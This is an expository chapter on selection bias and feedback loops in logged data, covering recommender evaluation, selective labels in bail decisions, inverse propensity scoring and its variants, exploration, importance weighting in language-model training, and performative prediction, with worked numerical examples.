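Jadidinejad and colleagues examined this with 104 models and four public datasets. On MovieLens, a standard collection of film ratings, the model BPR beat the model WMF by 0.373 to 0.369 on a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers then set aside the four most-rated of about 3,450 films. On the other films, which had 99% of the test ratings, WMF won by 0.350 to 0.339. BPR's overall lead came from those four films, where it scored 0.695 against WMF's 0.418.

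They describe this as Simpson's paradox, but it fits the term more loosely than the kidney stone example does, since each model won one of the two groups. It's also uncertain which model is better, because MovieLens has no ratings of randomly chosen films. The Yahoo songs and coats datasets do include ratings of randomly chosen items. On Yahoo, BPR beat a simpler model by 0.270 to 0.266 in the ordinary test but lost by 0.169 to 0.172 on the randomly chosen songs.

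Differences of 0.003 or 0.004 are weak evidence, and the comparison of all 104 models is better. The researchers ranked the models by the ordinary test and again by the random ratings, then measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.62 for Yahoo and 0.20 for the coats. Ignoring ties, the ordinary test put about 81% of pairs of models in the right order on Yahoo and about 60% on the coats, compared with 50% by chance.

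Leaving out the five most popular items in each dataset raised τ to 0.72 and 0.51. This supports the view that a few heavily promoted items distort the test, but when the score counted only the top five places in each list, leaving out the popular songs lowered agreement on Yahoo from 0.60 to 0.41. The study had no record of what the original systems had shown and used the number of ratings to estimate exposure, so it can't fully separate items that a system promoted from items that people sought out.

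### Selective labels

In recommenders, the system and the user together determine which outcomes are observed. In many other settings a human official does, for reasons only partly recorded in the data. Bail is the standard example. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. A judge had to decide whether to release each defendant before trial, based under state law only on whether the defendant was likely to return to court. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear, but there is no such outcome for the defendants who were jailed.

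*The Selective Labels Problem*, also from 2017, is named after this situation, in which the outcomes (the "labels" for training a model) exist only because of decisions that people have already made. It is more one-sided than ordinary bandit feedback, because showing any film reveals something about that film, while jailing a defendant reveals nothing about whether that person would have come to court.

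Suppose 100 defendants have identical records on paper. The judge, who can also see how they behave in court, releases the 70 who seem reliable, and 10% of them fail to appear. Of the 30 the judge jails, 40% would have failed to appear. A model trained on the released defendants will predict a 10% risk for anyone with this record. The risk for the whole group is 19%, so releasing all 100 on the model's advice would lead to almost twice as many failures to appear as predicted.

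Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges without guessing the missing outcomes. Cases go to whichever judge is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with the people whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released, all of whom have recorded outcomes, and let the algorithm pick which of them to jail. Stricter judges had jailed an extra 13.0% of defendants and so reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction by jailing an extra 6.3%.

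The paper's more famous estimate is that the algorithm could cut failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people. This is harder to support, because the algorithm would release some defendants whom judges had jailed. The researchers filled in these defendants' missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records, which assumes that whatever else the judges noticed made no difference. The assumption has some support, because a rule that used only the record to predict whom judges would typically release, and released those defendants, did better than the judges. The judges' unrecorded impressions therefore seem to have been mostly noise, but that may not be true for doctors, lenders or research supervisors.

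*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that when outcomes are seen only for selected cases, the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail, even if the data include every relevant factor. For example, if judges always jail a certain kind of defendant, the log contains no released defendants of that kind. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, connects the issue to the growing use of AI in decisions in medicine, finance and criminal justice.

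### Why more of the same data does not help

Random error shrinks as a log grows, which makes it tempting to hope that selection bias will too. But a larger log only gives a more precise estimate of the average outcome among *recorded* cases. If p is the chance that a case ends up in the log with its outcome and y is that outcome, the recorded average differs from the true one by

bias = Cov(p, y) / mean of p,

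where Cov(p, y) is the covariance, a measure of how far p and y rise and fall together. For the film sequel with 3.82 stars in the log, the covariance is 0.45 and the mean of p is 0.55, which gives the excess of 0.82. The number of rows doesn't appear in the formula. The bias disappears if p and y are unrelated, as they are when a server loses rows at random, and it stays the same if the site gets ten times as many visitors who behave in the same way.

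More data can make the problem worse. In the milder version of the query example, with the 60/40 assignment, A leads by 1.4 points although B is the better method. With 1,000 queries, the standard error of that difference is about 2.9 points, so a careful analyst would call it a tie. With 100,000 queries, the standard error is about 0.3 points and the lead is nearly five standard errors, so an analyst using any ordinary significance test would wrongly conclude that A is better.

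A bigger log does help if some hard queries went to A, some easy ones went to B, and the log records which were which, because the small groups then become large enough to compare. The original table is weakest for A on hard queries, where it has only 20 cases. But a bigger log still can't help with items that the system never shows. Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* that methods for correcting position bias usually assume users have at least a small chance of seeing every relevant item, whereas many systems show only the top k.

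## Correcting for selection: reweighting the log and adding randomness

When a system records the probability of each action it took, an analyst can undo much of the selection in its log. The standard method is *inverse propensity scoring* (IPS), which gives more weight to the outcomes of actions the system rarely took. Pollsters use the same idea. If only one in ten young people answers a survey, the pollster counts each of those answers ten times.

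### The basic correction

Write π₀ for the logging policy and π for a new policy that nobody has run. IPS estimates the new policy's value as

V̂(π) = (1/n) · Σ w · r, with w = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x),

where the sum runs over the n rows of the log and π₀(a | x) is the propensity p recorded in each row. To see why this works, consider the average of w · r over many rows. In context x, the logging policy takes action a with probability π₀(a | x) and gets q(x, a) on average, so the overall average is

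Σ P(x) · π₀(a | x) · [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] · q(x, a) = Σ P(x) · π(a | x) · q(x, a) = V(π).

The two π₀ terms cancel and leave the value of the new policy.

Reweighting works only if the recorded propensities are correct and the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy would take.

Take the assistant from the previous section, whose raw success rates were 78% for method A and 47% for B, although B was better on both easy and hard queries. For a policy that always uses B, the weight is 1/p on rows where B ran and 0 on the others. B succeeded on 68 easy queries, where its propensity was 0.1, and on 54 hard ones, where it was 0.9. The estimates for the two policies are

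always B: (68/0.1 + 54/0.9) / 1,000 = 0.74

always A: (576/0.9 + 4/0.1) / 1,000 = 0.68.

Both estimates are correct but noisy. Each of the 68 easy successes counts ten times, so together they make up 680 of the 740 successes credited to B, and a few more or fewer would have changed B's estimate a lot. The standard errors are about 0.08 for B and 0.03 for A, so the gap of 0.06 in this log could be due to chance. Running B on 1,000 new queries would estimate its success rate with a standard error of about 0.014.

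A common way to express this loss is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², which falls as the weights become more unequal. For B it is about 122, although B ran on 260 queries.

### Reducing the noise

The simplest remedy is *clipping*, which replaces each weight w with min(M, w) for some cap M. This keeps any single row from dominating the estimate, but the estimate is no longer correct on average. With M = 5, B's standard error falls by half, to 0.04, but its estimate falls from 0.74 to 0.40, and A is ahead again at 0.66. Clipping reduces the large weights that corrected for selection in the log, so it favours the options the logging policy chose more often. A higher cap reduces this bias but adds noise.

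*Self-normalisation* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rows:

V̂(π) = Σ w · r / Σ w.

The weights average 1 in a large enough log, but in a small one they may average 1.2, which would inflate the plain estimate by roughly a fifth. Dividing by the sum of the weights, called self-normalisation, removes this error. The resulting estimate is slightly biased in small logs but approaches the true value as the log grows. Self-normalisation cuts the standard error for B from 0.079 to 0.035 but raises the standard error for A from 0.025 to 0.031.

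Jeunen (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, explains how it can backfire. One can also reduce noise by subtracting a baseline β from every reward and adding it back at the end:

V̂(π) = β + (1/n) · Σ w · (r − β).

In large logs, self-normalisation is equivalent to setting β to the policy's own value. The best β is Cov(w, wr) / Var(w), which usually differs from that value and which the analyst can estimate from the log. For A, the best β is 0.23, while A's value is 0.68. Jeunen proved that the best β gives no more error than self-normalisation once the log is large enough. The difference is negligible when the new policy resembles the old one, and self-normalisation remains a reasonable default in very small logs.

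*Doubly robust* estimation goes further and replaces the single baseline with a prediction for each context and action. It starts from a reward model q̂(x, a), fitted to the log, and uses the weighted rows only to correct the model's mistakes:

V̂(π) = (1/n) · Σ [ q̂(x, π) + w · (r − q̂(x, a)) ],

where q̂(x, π) is the model's average prediction for the actions that π would take. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, showed that the remaining bias is the average product of two errors, one in the reward model and one in the propensities. Suppose the model overrates every outcome by 0.1 and the recorded propensities are 25% too high. For a policy worth 0.74, the doubly robust estimate is off by 0.02, compared with 0.1 for the model alone and about 0.15 for IPS. If either part is right, the bias disappears. The cost is a second model to build and maintain,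 and a bad one can add noise.

This is how the methods do on the assistant's log, with the standard error after each estimate:

| Method | Always A | Always B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IPS | 0.68 ± 0.025 | 0.74 ± 0.079 |
| Clipped at 5 | 0.66 ± 0.019 | 0.40 ± 0.040 |
| Self-normalised | 0.68 ± 0.031 | 0.74 ± 0.035 |
| Best single baseline | 0.68 ± 0.023 | 0.74 ± 0.033 |
| Doubly robust, with a model that knows the difficulty | 0.68 ± 0.023 | 0.74 ± 0.033 |

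Even with the doubly robust estimates, the gap between A and B is only 1.5 standard errors. Reaching two standard errors would take a log of about 1,700 queries, compared with about 9,000 using plain IPS.

Dudík and colleagues tested the method on nine classification datasets, which they turned into logs by revealing the outcome of only one random answer per example. On a dataset of letters with 26 possible answers, the typical error in estimating a classifier's error rate was 0.030 for the doubly robust method, 0.049 for IPS and 0.213 for the reward model alone. In a test on visits to an Internet portal, the doubly robust method's error was on average 13.6% lower than that of IPS.

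### Choosing a policy from the log

If an analyst searches thousands of policies for the best one, instead of evaluating a single policy, some estimates will be too high by luck, and the search will tend to pick those policies.

Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, describe an extreme case that they call propensity overfitting. Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions and 1,000 possible answers, the right answer has a reward of 2 and a wrong one has a reward of 1, and the logging policy answers at random. If no question appears twice in the log, a policy that repeats every logged answer gets a weight of 1,000 on every row. IPS then estimates the policy's value at 1,000 or more, though no policy can be worth more than 2. Self-normalisation divides that estimate by the average weight, which is also 1,000, and returns a number between 1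 and 2.

The average weight should be close to 1, so it is a useful check. When the researchers trained policies on four datasets without self-normalisation, the average weight under the chosen policy ranged from 1.23 to 5.35. With self-normalisation it was between 0.82 and 0.98, and the policies made fewer mistakes on all four datasets. On one dataset, the average number of wrong labels per item fell from 4.52 to 3.88.

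Both versions used *counterfactual risk minimisation*, which Swaminathan and Joachims had introduced earlier the same year. It chooses the policy with the lowest value of

estimated loss + λ · √(Var(u) / n),

where u is the clipped weight times the loss in each row, and λ sets how cautious to be. A policy whose estimate depends on a few heavily weighted rows has a large penalty, so the search prefers policies that the log can say something definite about. On a dataset with 22 possible labels, the logging policy got 3.4 labels wrong per item. Learning with clipped IPS reduced this to 2.8, and adding the penalty reduced it to 2.2. On another dataset the same penalty improved the result only from 0.921 to 0.918.

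Jeunen and colleagues also found that the penalty helped little in their simulated shop with ten items, though they expected it to matter more with a larger catalogue or a worse logging policy. The penalty is also awkward to compute because the variance depends on the whole log at once. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, a 2025 thesis, notes that this full pass over the data scales poorly. A later variant estimates the risk from random samples of the log instead.

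### Catalogues with a million items

If a logging policy picks uniformly from a million items, each matching row has a weight of up to a million. One remedy is to group similar items and weight by the group:

w = π(c | x) / π₀(c | x),

where c is the group that contains the item. With 1,000 equal groups, no weight exceeds 1,000. The cost is that the estimate can no longer tell which item in a group is best. How well this works depends on the grouping, and Chandak, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Context-Action Embedding Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, learn a representation of items and contexts from the log itself, chosen to minimise the error of the final estimate. It had a lower error than the alternatives on one synthetic and one real dataset.

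But a more accurate estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a better policy. In *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, Aouali and Sakhi (2025) argue that with very large catalogues, finding a good policy is harder than estimating its value. When a policy is trained on the IPS estimate, the update towards a successful item is proportional to the policy's current probability of choosing that item, so a policy that starts out spread over a million items barely changes. They show that training can stall for a number of steps that grows with the catalogue, and that the number of poor solutions where it can get stuck may grow exponentially.

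Their alternative is to imitate the successful rows, by maximising

(1/n) · Σ [r / max(p, τ)] · log π(a | x),

where τ is a floor that keeps rare actions from getting enormous weights. The logarithm removes the stalling, and for a common type of model it also guarantees that there are no poor solutions to get stuck in. On datasets with 60,000 films, 200,000 Twitch streams and a million books, objectives of this kind produced better policies than every IPS-based method, including those designed for large catalogues. They were also much less sensitive to training settings. As estimates of a policy's value they are useless, so an operator who trains this way still needs one of the other methods, or a live test, to decide whether to release the result.

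Earlier results from Dudík and colleagues hint at the same thing. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the doubly robust method and IPS estimated error rates equally well, but a classifier trained with the doubly robust estimates got 9% of the digits wrong, compared with 64% for IPS.

### Clicks in a ranked list

In a list of search results, the unknown probability is usually the user's. The operator knows which result was fifth but not whether anyone looked at it. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, treat the chance of looking as the propensity. In the usual model of position bias, with p_k as the chance that a user examines position k,

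P(click) = p_k · P(relevant),

and weighting each click by 1/p_k recovers the relevance. Suppose a result in first place, which everyone examines, gets 80 clicks in 1,000 searches, and one in fifth place, which a fifth of users examine, gets 30. The weighted counts are 80 and 150, so the fifth result is relevant to almost twice as many people. The method needs no judgment about non-clicks.

To estimate p_k, an operator can run a small experiment that randomly swaps the result in position k with the one at the top. If the same result gets 150 clicks per 1,000 searches at the top and 30 in fifth place, p₅ is a fifth of p₁. Only the ratios matter for ranking. The swaps make some pages worse, but they are needed only during a pilot study. If even a pilot is impractical, *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) proposes using a language model to estimate p_k.

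Estimating p_k from an ordinary log is risky. Good search engines put relevant results at the top, so a high click rate there reflects both attention and relevance, as *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) points out. The same paper argues that the chance of a click also depends on the quality of the whole page, so it adds a second weight for each query.

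*Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) objects that a single p_k describes an "average" user. If half the users examine fifth place 35% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, the average is 20%. But if both groups like the result equally, seven in eight clicks on it come from the more patient half. Weighting all these clicks equally would therefore make the data from lower positions mostly reflect the patient users' tastes.

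### Why long texts are hard

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The IPS weight is therefore also a product:

w = w₁ · w₂ · … · w_T,

where w_t is the new model's probability of token t, given the text before it, divided by the old model's. Small differences multiply. If the new model is 5% more likely than the old one to write each token of a 200-token answer, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it is 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. In a batch of 100 answers where one has a weight of 17,000 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 1.01, so training would in practice learn from a single answer. The weights on long records of agents' work span several orders of magnitude, according to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*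 (2026).

The usual compromise is to weight each token by its own ratio w_t and ignore the other tokens' ratios. In the example, every weight is then 1.05. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes this as standard practice because it keeps training stable. However, it introduces bias, because the ratio corrects for the choice of the next token but not for the preceding text, which the old model wrote and the new one might never have produced.

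*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a compromise: multiply only the ratios up to the current token. This corrects for the preceding text without adding noise from later tokens. Halfway through the example answer, the weight would be about 130 instead of 17,000, though 130 is still large.

How much the token-by-token shortcut can distort training depends on the length of the text and the distance between the models. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), which concerns training on agents' long tasks, gives the bound

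error ≤ A · T² · κ,

where T is the number of tokens, κ is the average difference between the two models per token (measured by the KL divergence), and A limits how much better or worse than average any action can be. If the text is twice as long, the models have to be four times closer for the same guarantee. This is a worst case, but it helps explain why Cursor and others keep training close to on-policy.

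Even a single token can have a very large ratio if the old model gave it a very low probability, because the ratio has no upper limit. According to *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026), a few such tokens can dominate an update. Many training methods therefore clip the ratios, which introduces some bias, as in the assistant example. *EPIC* (2026) lists several of these methods, including PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far one update can move the model, and GSPO, which clips the geometric mean of an answer's ratios. That mean is 1.05 in the example, but GSPO gives every token in the answer the same weight, whether or not the token's own probability changed.

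### When the conditions fail

Many deployed systems always show the item with the highest score. Every logged action then has a propensity of 1 and every alternative has 0, so the log contains no outcomes for the alternatives that could be reweighted. Swaminathan and Joachims tested how much randomness their method needs by making the logging policy steadily more predictable. The method kept outperforming the logging policy while some randomness remained, but eventually only matched it.

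Two methods partly solve this problem. The method for clicks works with a fixed ranking because users vary in what they examine. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) also uses the randomness in users' behaviour, with the probability of a click as the weight. Its estimates were much less biased than existing ones when the logging policy was completely deterministic. Both methods need a good model of how people click, and neither can show how appealing an item is if it never appeared on the page.

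Propensities can also be wrong. If the assistant's log gave B's propensity on easy queries as 0.2 instead of 0.1, IPS would put B at 0.40. The average weight would be 0.6, which should alert the analyst. Self-normalisation would raise the estimate to 0.67, and doubly robust estimation with a good reward model would restore it to 0.74. But checking the average weight can miss errors that cancel out, so having the system record the probability when it acts is safer than reconstructing it later.

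The most serious objection concerns hidden causes. Suppose the assistant's log records neither difficulty nor propensities. Because B handled 26% of the queries, an analyst might use 0.26 as B's propensity for every query. The estimate would then be 122/0.26/1,000 = 0.47, the same as the misleading raw success rate. If the system had stored the probabilities it used, 0.1 and 0.9, IPS would give 0.74 even though the analyst could not see which queries were hard. A hidden cause does not bias the IPS estimate if it affects the choice only through a probability that the system recorded.

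When people make the choice, nobody records the probability of each option. A judge cannot say that a defendant had a 30% chance of release, and a researcher who picks one of three suggested experiments cannot say how likely each was to be picked. The analyst then has to estimate propensities from whatever the log contains. Doubly robust estimation cannot correct for a factor missing from the log, because both of its models lack that factor.

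### Exploration

*Exploration* means taking some actions to learn their outcomes. It provides results for options the system would otherwise never try, which reweighting cannot do. Choosing actions at random also makes them independent of any hidden causes of the outcome.

The simplest method is *epsilon-greedy*, which takes the action that looks best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one at random. The ten-article news site from the first section used it with ε = 0.1. Suppose readers click on their favourite 5% of the time and on the other articles 3% of the time. The site shows something other than the favourite on 9% of visits, which lowers its click rate by 0.18 percentage points and loses it 3.6% of its clicks. A million visits then yield about 10,000 outcomes for each of the other articles.

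Epsilon-greedy keeps showing articles at random, even ones that are clearly bad. *Thompson sampling* explores only where there is real doubt about which action is best. The system keeps a range of plausible values for each action, draws one value at random from each range, and takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose one article has 500 clicks from 10,000 showings, and a new one has none from 20. If the system starts by treating all click rates as equally likely, the new article wins about a third of the draws. If it still has no clicks after 200 showings, it wins about once in 30,000. With Thompson sampling, the propensities change with every click and have no simple formula, so the system usually has to estimate them by repeating the draw many times.

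Researchers measure the reward lost through exploration as *regret*, the total difference between what the best actions would have earned and what the chosen ones earned. If a system learns about each item separately, regret grows quickly with the size of the catalogue, because every item needs its own trials. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, reduces regret by letting items share information, so that a click on one crime novel also helps predict interest in others. When a few shared traits explain most of the differences between items, the bound on regret depends on an effective number of items far smaller than the actual number.

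The harm from exploration falls on users, and it can be much worse than being shown a dull article. A court, for example, could not release defendants at random to fill the gaps in its data. An operator can limit the harm by exploring only among options that already look acceptable, but then the log still has no outcomes for the rest.

The benefits are harder to measure. *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) used a Yahoo log of news articles shown at random. It reconstructed the log that a given model would have collected by keeping only the rows where that model would have picked the article shown. On the random log, the ranking model WARP scored higher than BPR, 0.240 to 0.222. On the log that BPR would have collected, BPR scored higher, 0.852 to 0.839. When BPR chose articles with some randomness, the two were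 nearly equal, at 0.796 and 0.797. These differences are in the expected direction but smaller than the margins of error.

Exploration can also benefit people other than those who see the experimental items. An ordinary A/B test can miss this benefit, because videos discovered through one group soon become available to the other. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes a three-month study on a short-video platform with billions of users that divided the videos as well as the users to avoid this problem. Exploration gave new and little-known videos more exposure. This enlarged the pool of videos that people could discover, which improved users' experience over the long term.

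## Feedback loops: when a model produces its own training data

The corrections in the last section treat the log as fixed. But a deployed system keeps adding to its log and retraining on it, so a mistake in one version of the model can shape the data that trains the next.

A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data on which its next version trains. This happens in three ways. The model can change which data the operator collects, as when a film site gets no ratings for films it never shows. It can change what people want or do, as when someone comes to like crime dramas more because the site keeps offering them. Its outputs can also end up in the training set, as when a programmer publishes code that an assistant wrote and a later model trains on it.

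All three can happen at once, but they need different remedies. For example, showing more of the catalogue fills gaps in the ratings but doesn't undo a change in taste.

### How a bad start can last

Suppose an app can offer each visitor either a chess puzzle or a crossword. Visitors open the chess puzzle 50% of the time and the crossword 55% of the time, but the app starts without these rates. After showing each option ten times, it has logged six opens for the chess puzzle and four for the crossword. From then on, it always shows whichever has the higher logged open rate.

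As the app shows the chess puzzle more often, its average moves from 60% towards the true 50%. That is still above the crossword's recorded 40%, so the app keeps showing the chess puzzle unless an unlucky run takes its average below 40%, which has about a 15% chance of happening and would give the crossword another try. Otherwise, for as long as it runs, the app misses one in eleven of the opens it would get from the crossword. This kind of bad luck is common, since with these two true rates the chess puzzle will be ahead about a third of the time after ten showings of each.

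The app corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates, because it shows an overrated puzzle more often and collects new outcomes for it, but stops showing an underrated one. An operator who compares the app's predictions with new outcomes will find them very accurate, because all the new outcomes are for the chess puzzle. Showing the crossword at random now and then would end the lock-in.

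### Equal items, unequal shares

A loop can also produce a clear winner between two equally good items. The standard model of this is the *Pólya urn*. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, we draw a ball at random and return it with another of the same colour. For a music service, the colours are two equally good songs and the balls are past plays. The service picks a song with probability proportional to its play count, and the listener plays it, which adds one to that count.

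If the first draw is red, the next is red with probability 2/3. The chance of adding two red balls in two draws is therefore 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/3, the same as the chance of adding two blue balls or one of each. Likewise, after 100 draws, every number of added red balls from 0 to 100 is equally likely. In the long run, red's share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so half the time one of the two songs gets more than three quarters of all plays.

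The share also settles, because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills. An analyst who saw one song hold 80% of plays for months would naturally conclude that listeners preferred it.

Luck matters less when there are more balls at the start. With one ball of each colour, the standard deviation of the final share is 29 percentage points. With ten of each it is 11 points, and with a hundred of each it is 3.5. A service can therefore limit the effect of luck by giving new songs a good number of plays before it starts using popularity to pick songs. Picking songs in proportion to the *square* of their plays increases the effect, and one song will eventually get every further play.

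### When exposure changes taste

So far the users' tastes have stayed fixed. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens when they don't. They use "filter bubble" for a system's narrow selection of content and "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on a person's interest. In the simplest version of their model, a user's interest μ in an item changes with each exposure according to

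μ_next = (1 + k) · μ + b,

where a negative μ means dislike, and k and b describe how exposure affects this user. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k however often the item appears. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially away from that level. With b = 0 and k = 0.1, an interest of 1 becomes 2.6 after ten exposures, and a mild dislike of −0.5 becomes −1.3.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests *weakly degenerate* if they stray arbitrarily far from where they started, even if they sometimes return, and *strongly degenerate* if they move away for good. When interests change partly at random, weak degeneracy requires little more than a threshold above which interest has some chance of rising and below which it has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires each change to be limited in size and extreme interests to become more extreme by at least some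 fixed amount on average.

They then simulated one user and 100 items for 5,000 rounds, with five items shown per round. Clicking an item changed the user's interest in it by a fixed amount between −0.01 and 0.01, which differed from item to item, and skipping it changed that interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. Four of the five recommenders soon narrowed their selection to roughly the five items whose appeal grew fastest with clicks. The fifth, which chose at random, also changed the user's interests, but much more slowly.

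More accurate recommenders sped up the degeneration. One that knew the user's current interests exactly caused faster degeneration than two that had to learn them from clicks. Adding a little noise to the exact recommender's choices sped it up further, because the recommender then found items whose appeal grew even faster. A steady supply of new items helped because the system could limit how often it showed each one. With Thompson sampling, the number of items had to grow in proportion to time to stop the degeneration.

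These results assume that clicking on something makes people like it more. People also get bored, which corresponds to a negative k and prevents the runaway effect. The measure can also make small changes in behaviour look large. In this simulation, an interest of 5 already gives a click probability of 99.3%, so a rise from 5 to 50 counts as substantial degeneration even though the user's behaviour barely changes. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe interests directly, which makes the theory hard to test.

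### When retraining settles, and where

*Performative prediction*, introduced in the first section, covers any case where a model changes the data it will later train on. Write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ. Retraining then means choosing

θ_next = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ).

A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same model. *Performative Prediction* proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

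ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the *sensitivity*, which limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. The *strong convexity* γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The *smoothness* β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. Together they ensure that changing the deployed model by one unit changes the next one by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, the changes shrink with every round and approach zero. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge.

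An example adapted from the same paper shows what a stable model can look like. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have steady jobs and half don't. If everyone paid the same interest rate, 40% of the first half and 60% of the second would default. But the bank charges higher rates to applicants it thinks are risky, which makes them more likely to default, and lower rates to the others. For every 10 percentage points that the bank's predicted default rate for a group is above or below 50%, the group's actual default rate rises or falls by 3 points.

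The bank's first model predicts that 60% of applicants without steady jobs will default, and 63% do. The retrained model predicts 63%, and 63.9% default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 64.3%. An auditor who compared the two rates would find nothing wrong, although 4.3 percentage points of those defaults happened only because the bank predicted them.

A stable model may not be the most accurate one available. The *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error on the data that it causes. In this example, it predicts 75% for applicants without steady jobs, and 67.5% of them default. Its mean squared error is 0.225, against 0.230 for the stable model. It is less well calibrated, but its error is lower because it pushes the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. This optimum is worse for the applicants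 without steady jobs than the stable point. *Performative Prediction* showed that the two models must be close together when the loss is strongly convex and the data depend only weakly on the model.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that when the data react more strongly, with ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining can converge to the model with the highest error. This can also happen in the bank example. Suppose the two groups are identical, each with a 50% default rate when the bank predicts 50%, and raising or lowering the prediction by 10 points moves the actual rate 6 points in the same direction. Predicting 50% for everyone is stable, with an error of 0.25. If the bank instead predicted 100% for one group and 0% for the other, 80% and 20% would default, and its error would fall to 0.20. Treating the groups equally by predicting 50% for both is therefore the least accurate choice,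 which seems a good reason not to judge a feedback loop by prediction error alone.

Some feedback loops have no stable model. Suppose a navigation app predicts the chance of a jam on one road. If the prediction is below 50%, drivers take the road and cause a jam; otherwise they avoid it and it stays clear. If the app retrains each day on only the latest day's data, its predictions will alternate between 0% and 100% and always be wrong.

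Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, got around this by letting the operator switch at random between several models. If the app predicts 49% on half the days and 51% on the others, the road jams half the time, and no fixed prediction would have done noticeably better on the same days. They proved that a random mixture of all the models an algorithm has produced comes close to stability, however people react, provided the algorithm has *no regret*, meaning its average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. Gradient descent has no regret for convex losses. With squared loss, retraining on the whole history instead of the latest data also has no regret, and in this example it brings the prediction close to 50%. The road still jams on half the days, so a stable app doesn't necessarily help drivers.

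### Popularity and sameness in simulations

Researchers have mostly used simulations to study how feedback loops affect a whole catalogue. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) started from about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender trained on the ratings and gave everyone a list. Simulated users picked films from their lists, and the researchers added these picks to the data with estimated ratings.

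The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three algorithms. It rose fastest under the ranking model BPR, which also recommended a shrinking share of the catalogue. Men's and women's records became more similar in their mix of genres, mainly because women's records moved towards the overall average. Men had supplied 75% of the original ratings, so their tastes dominated everyone's recommendations.

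The rise in average popularity follows almost directly from the simulation's set-up. Suppose the films in a log of a million ratings have an average popularity of 1,000, and users add 50,000 picks with an average of 1,500. The new average is 1,024. If the recommender always favours films more popular than the log's average, that average must keep rising. The simulated users chose only by a film's place in the list, so they could not reject a popular film that didn't suit them. Mansoury and colleagues say the change is in how the system represents people's tastes, not in the tastes themselves.

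In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items every round. Each user picked one item per round and never picked the same item twice. The researchers compared four ordinary recommenders with one that chose at random and an ideal one that had access to every user's tastes. They ran each in ten simulated worlds, training it either once after 50 rounds or in every round from the eleventh on.

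The researchers measured *homogenisation* by pairing each user with the most similar other user and dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. If two people have each chosen 100 items and share 50, the result is 50/150, or 33%. Some overlap is good because people with similar tastes should like similar things, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that occurred under the ideal recommender.

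When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. When they were trained repeatedly, the excess similarity kept growing under all four ordinary recommenders, without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed their choices. Users who got the least enjoyment tended to be the most homogenised. Randomly paired users became most alike under a recommender based on overall popularity. They became least alike under one that matched items to users by their attributes, but were still more similar than the ideal.

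Ranking strongly influenced what the simulated users chose. On average they already knew 98% of how much they would enjoy an item, yet an item in tenth place had to appeal to them over six times as much as the item in first place before they would pick it. Chaney and colleagues say that their results held with other assumptions about position. But repeated training also gives the model more data than single training does, so comparing the two can't show that the loop itself caused the homogenisation.

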